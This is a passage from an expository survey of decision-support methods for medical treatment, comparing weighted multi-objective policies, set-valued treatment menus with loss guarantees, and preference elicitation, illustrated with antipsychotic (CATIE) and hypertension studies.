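|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8 − 6w | w is at most 3/7 |
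| B | 5 | 6 | 5 + w | w is from 3/7 to 3/4 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 2 + 5w | w is at least 3/4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 + w | never |

A, B and C are nondominated in the same sense as the prompting policies in the dementia case, but here the patient sees the list and can choose from it without putting a number on w. To choose between A and B, she only has to decide whether 3 more points of symptom relief are worth 4 fewer points of weight control.

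Real treatment involves a sequence of drugs, and the best first drug depends on what the patient would take next. Lizotte and colleagues used data from CATIE, an 18-month American trial of antipsychotics. Most patients began on one of five randomly assigned drugs. Those who stopped taking their first drug could move to a second, drawn from a set that depended on whether the first had failed to control their symptoms or had caused unacceptable side effects. The outcomes were symptoms, body mass index and quality of life at the end of each patient's time in the study, all converted to percentiles so that higher was better.

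The method works backwards, starting with the second drug. For each outcome, it fits a separate linear regression that predicts the patient's score from the drug and her condition. With two outcomes, each drug's predicted reward is a straight line in w, so the best drug changes only at a few switch points. For the first drug, the method fits another regression to the value of the best second drug. This value depends on w, but both the value and the fitted regression change linearly between neighbouring switch points, so fitting the regression at those points gives the exact result for every w. The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, although in the CATIE analysis the recommended drug was mostly the same in neighbouring pieces.

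For a patient starting treatment, olanzapine was best if only symptoms mattered, and ziprasidone was best if only weight mattered. Perphenazine and quetiapine were never best, whatever the patient's condition or priorities. When quality of life was added as a third outcome, no drug could be ruled out for every patient. Among patients with moderate symptoms who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, the priority given to weight usually determined which drug was best. The relative priority of symptoms and quality of life made little difference, probably because the two tend to improve together.

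The analysis gives no margins of error for the switch points and doesn't correct for missing data. A patient close to a switch point should therefore treat the two drugs as roughly equal.

The scale of the outcomes can also mislead her. A priority of one half makes one percentile of weight worth one percentile of symptoms, which is an arbitrary exchange rate. If the weight-control scores in the example were 50 times as large, the switch points would fall from 0.43 and 0.75 to about 0.01 and 0.06. Someone who set a slider to the middle to express no strong preference would then get C, the treatment with the worst symptom relief. Rescaling would not change the order of the treatments along the priority scale. It also would not change her choice between 3 points of one outcome and 4 of the other, provided she sees the original scores.

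### Preferences that change, and moderate drugs

A single value of w has to hold for the whole course of treatment. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, object that a patient's experience of one drug may change what she wants from the next. They also argue that weighted sums eliminate moderate drugs too readily. Suppose two drugs score (1, 9) and (9, 1) on two outcomes and a third scores (4.9, 4.9). At every w, one of the extreme drugs has a weighted sum of at least 5, so the moderate drug is never ranked best. Yet a patient who dreads both bad symptoms and bad side effects might well choose it.

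They therefore compare the outcomes directly, without weights, and drop a drug only if another is clearly better. They applied several versions of this rule to data from 1,460 CATIE patients, with symptoms and body weight as the outcomes.

| A drug is dropped if | Average number of first drugs left, out of five |
|---|---|
| No fixed w makes it best | 2.26 |
| Another is at least as good on both outcomes and better on one | 4.14 |
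| Another is over 2.5 points better on one outcome and at most 2.5 points worse on the other | 4.30 |
| Another is over 2.5 points better on one outcome and no worse on the other, under some later policy | 2.56 |

In the second and third rows, a drug stays if it passes the test for at least one policy the patient might follow later. In the last row, it must pass for all of them, which protects a patient who later chooses a different kind of second drug. Considering many later policies takes a lot of computation. One group of patients had more than 10¹²⁴ possible second-phase policies, which Lizotte and Laber reduced to 1,213 by keeping only those that a linear rule could produce.

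They prefer rules that leave more choice, as long as the rules are otherwise acceptable. But the menu keeps 4.30 of the five drugs on average, so the patient and her doctor still have to do most of the choosing. An earlier version of the approach, *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012), handled only two treatments and at most two decisions.

### Menus with a limit on the total loss

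These menus list good treatments but don't limit how much a patient could lose through a long series of choices. Song and Marrero provide such a limit for problems where the planner is also unsure which model of the patient is right.

Their *set-valued policy* gives each state a menu of one or more actions, from which the user may pick any. A model M is one complete set of rewards and transition probabilities that the planner considers plausible. The loss from state s is

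L(s) = max over M of [ V*_M(s) − W_M(s) ],

where V*_M(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve under M, and W_M(s) is the value under the same M if the user always makes the worst choices on the menus. The menus are acceptable if L(s) is within a stated limit in every state. When every menu has just one action, L(s) is the ordinary max regret of that policy when it starts from s. The guarantee also covers users who choose at random or change their minds between visits.

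Small losses add up because a user can repeat them. Under one model, let ℓ(s,a) be the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. The total loss from the worst choices then satisfies

loss(s) = max over a on the menu of [ ℓ(s,a) + γ Σₜ P(t|s,a) loss(t) ].

For the household robot with r = 2, tidying once before leaving for the garden loses 1.3. But if tidying is always one of the choices offered, the user can have the robot tidy for ever, and the loss grows to 1.3/(1 − 0.9) = 13.

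Small losses also add up over yearly medical decisions. Health economists measure outcomes in *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a patient and her doctor make ten yearly decisions with γ = 0.97, and one treatment loses 0.005 QALYs each time they choose it. A single loss is well within a limit of 0.03 QALYs, but the discounted total for choosing it all ten times is about 0.044.

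### Why the guarantee is hard to check

To find L(s), the planner has to compare the best policy and the worst choices under the same model. Taking the highest V* from one model and the lowest W from another would be easier. This would never underestimate the loss, but it could greatly overestimate it, because it may count the same uncertain reward as high for the best policy and low for the user's choices. In one of Song and Marrero's examples, using the same value for both reduced the calculated loss from about 0.21 to its true value of 0.01.

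When only the rewards are uncertain, regret is largest at a corner of R. This need not hold when transitions are uncertain. Song and Marrero construct a three-state problem in which the loss is 1.43 at the worst corner but 1.63 at a point inside the set, so a planner that checked only corners could approve an unsafe policy.

Their proof that checking is NP-hard uses the uncertain transitions to encode the problem of deciding whether a network's nodes can be split into two groups with at least a given number of links between them. A policy breaks its loss limit exactly when such a split exists. The proof uses known rewards and menus of one action each, so checking is hard even without offering choices.

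Finding the best menus is NP-hard even when the model is known, if some actions are more useful to offer than others. Each extra action uses up part of the permitted loss, and the goal is to find the most useful set of actions that stays within that limit. This is the *knapsack problem* of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit.

Song and Marrero therefore work with upper bounds on the loss. Their algorithm starts from a policy whose bound is within the limit, tries adding one action at a time, and keeps each addition only if the bound stays within the limit. It may leave out an action that would have been safe, but the menus it certifies always meet the limit.

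### The hypertension study

Song and Marrero tested the method on drug treatment for high blood pressure, which increases the risk of heart attack and stroke. They modelled 4,590 people aged 40 to 60 from a US health survey, none of whom had reported a heart attack or stroke. Each plan covered ten yearly decisions, with up to 196 drug combinations to choose from. They measured the reward in QALYs, with a deduction for the burden of taking medication.

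The uncertainty in this study was about patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol, not their preferences. Three unknown numbers moved the forecasts for systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol up or down. The ranges were wide. By the tenth year, the median range for systolic pressure extended about 44 mmHg above and below the central forecast. The method also allows uncertain rewards, but Song and Marrero used fixed values for the burden of medication and the effects of the drugs in this study.

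In the population Song and Marrero studied, about 32.0 million American adults had more than one admissible treatment at some point. With a loss limit of 0.03 QALYs, or about 11 days in full health, they certified plans with alternatives for 93.6 per cent of these adults. When they built the menus from the central forecast alone, only 0.2 per cent of the adults had a plan that met the limit under all the forecasts. The other plans also offered choices, but the largest loss found in each had a median of 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit.

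For 3.4 per cent of adults, no plan could meet the limit. Most were under 50 and had a low risk of heart attack and stroke. The best treatment was few drugs in some of their possible futures and much more intensive in others, so no single plan came close to the best in every future.

Patients could follow several common preferences within the certified menus. Under the central forecast, always choosing the option with the fewest drugs lost an average of 0.0030 QALYs, about one day, compared with always choosing the best option on the menu. Changing drugs as rarely as possible lost 0.0023 QALYs and avoided 1.6 changes over ten years. Of these patients, 98.4 per cent could avoid at least one class of drug throughout. Even the worst choices on the menus lost an average of only 0.0067 QALYs compared with the best possible plan.

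### What happens if the uncertainty is about preferences

The same guarantee can produce strange menus when the unknown is what the patient wants. In the four-treatment example, suppose any w between 0 and 1 is plausible. The most a patient could lose is 5 with treatment A, 3 with B, 6 with C and 5 with D. A loss limit of 5 therefore allows A, B and D, even though D is worse than B on both outcomes. It excludes C, the best treatment for someone who cares mostly about her weight.

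This happens because the guarantee assumes the patient might make the worst choice by her own standards. That is a sensible precaution when the unknown is her future blood pressure, which she can't foresee. But if she knows her priorities and can see the scores, she won't choose D over B, and she will choose C only if it suits her. When preferences are unknown, it makes more sense to keep every treatment that is best for at least one patient, as Lizotte does, than to keep those that are nearly best for all patients.

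### A few policies prepared in advance

A hospital may be unable to offer every treatment plan that would be best for somebody, because each one needs clinical validation. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz and colleagues study how to prepare k complete policies in advance and choose one once the true model is known. They look for the set of policies that minimises

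max over M of [ min over i of ( V*(M) − V(M, πᵢ) ) ],

where V*(M) is the optimal value under model M and V(M, πᵢ) is the value of the i-th prepared policy. The inner minimum reflects the fact that someone will choose the best of the k policies for the model that turns out to be true. With k = 1, this is ordinary minimax regret, which is already NP-hard.

On all six test problems, none of which was medical, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and on two of the problems it eliminated regret entirely. Further policies helped less and less.

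The four-treatment example follows the same pattern. If a clinic could offer only one treatment, B would have the smallest max regret, at 3. If it could offer two, the best pair would be A and C, with a max regret of about 0.82. That worst case is a patient with w near 0.55, who would have preferred B. Offering A, B and C reduces the max regret to zero. A clinic that started with B and added a second treatment would do slightly worse than one offering A and C, because any pair that includes B has a max regret of at least 1.

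When the patient's preferences are the unknown, "once the true model is known" means once she can tell which policy suits her. Her choice from the set then answers a comparison query with k options, like the menu of policies that Zhang, Durfee and Singh selected by expected value. She chooses once and follows that policy from then on, whereas Song and Marrero's menus allow a new choice at every visit, even if nobody ever learns which model is true.

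### Menus or questions

With a menu, the patient doesn't have to answer questions about imaginary gambles and can choose between treatments she could actually have. Her choice can also take into account reasons the model leaves out, such as an allergy or the cost of a drug. But she has to choose again at later visits, and each time someone has to explain how the options differ. The typical certified hypertension plan offered alternatives in 35 of the 60 combinations of year and health state. Song and Marrero say one reason doctors don't adopt treatment protocols is that they lack time to interpret lengthy advice. If the patient instead answers a question about her priorities, her answer can guide every later decision, as long as those priorities don't change.

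Doctor and patient may also disagree. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* criticises several treatment methods based on patients' preferences because they don't model such conflicts. Song and Marrero's guarantee holds no matter who chooses from the menu, but offering a menu doesn't determine who should choose. A doctor in a hurry could easily choose without telling the patient there were options.

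A menu can also hide a trade-off that the patient would have wanted to decide for herself. In the hypertension study, choosing the fewest drugs gained an average of 0.0005 QALYs within the ten years, because treatment was less of a burden, but lost 0.0035 afterwards through worse health. A patient who saw only that both options were within the limit wouldn't know that taking fewer drugs could worsen her health later.

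Some trade-offs are settled before the patient is offered a choice. A patient who hates taking pills might gladly give up 0.05 QALYs to avoid them, but the hypertension model uses a fixed figure for the burden of medication and leaves out a treatment that loses 0.05 QALYs by that figure. Similarly, the antipsychotic analysis didn't include toxicity as an outcome, although Lizotte and colleagues note that clozapine is much more toxic than the alternatives. When a first drug had failed to control symptoms, clozapine came out best for all patients except those with a strong preference for controlling their weight. In both cases, someone would have to ask the patient about the missing trade-off to learn what they want.

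Other researchers still try to learn patients' priorities. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) estimates them statistically. In a simulation modelled on the first phase of CATIE, its estimates were more accurate than those of an earlier method, which led to better treatment choices. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses comparisons answered by a simulated clinician, who weighs some symptoms differently depending on the patient's age and sex. Learning all of the clinician's priorities would take comparisons across all ages and both sexes, but judging a treatment for one kind of patient requires only the priorities for that kind.

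A planner can also combine the two approaches by asking questions about large trade-offs and offering menus for small ones. In the four-treatment example, a patient who cares only about symptoms would lose 6 points by taking C instead of A, so it is worth asking about her priorities before recommending a treatment. If her answers put her close to the switch point between A and B, the two treatments are worth nearly the same to her. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that in such cases she and her doctor can decide on other grounds, such as price or how often she has to take the drug.
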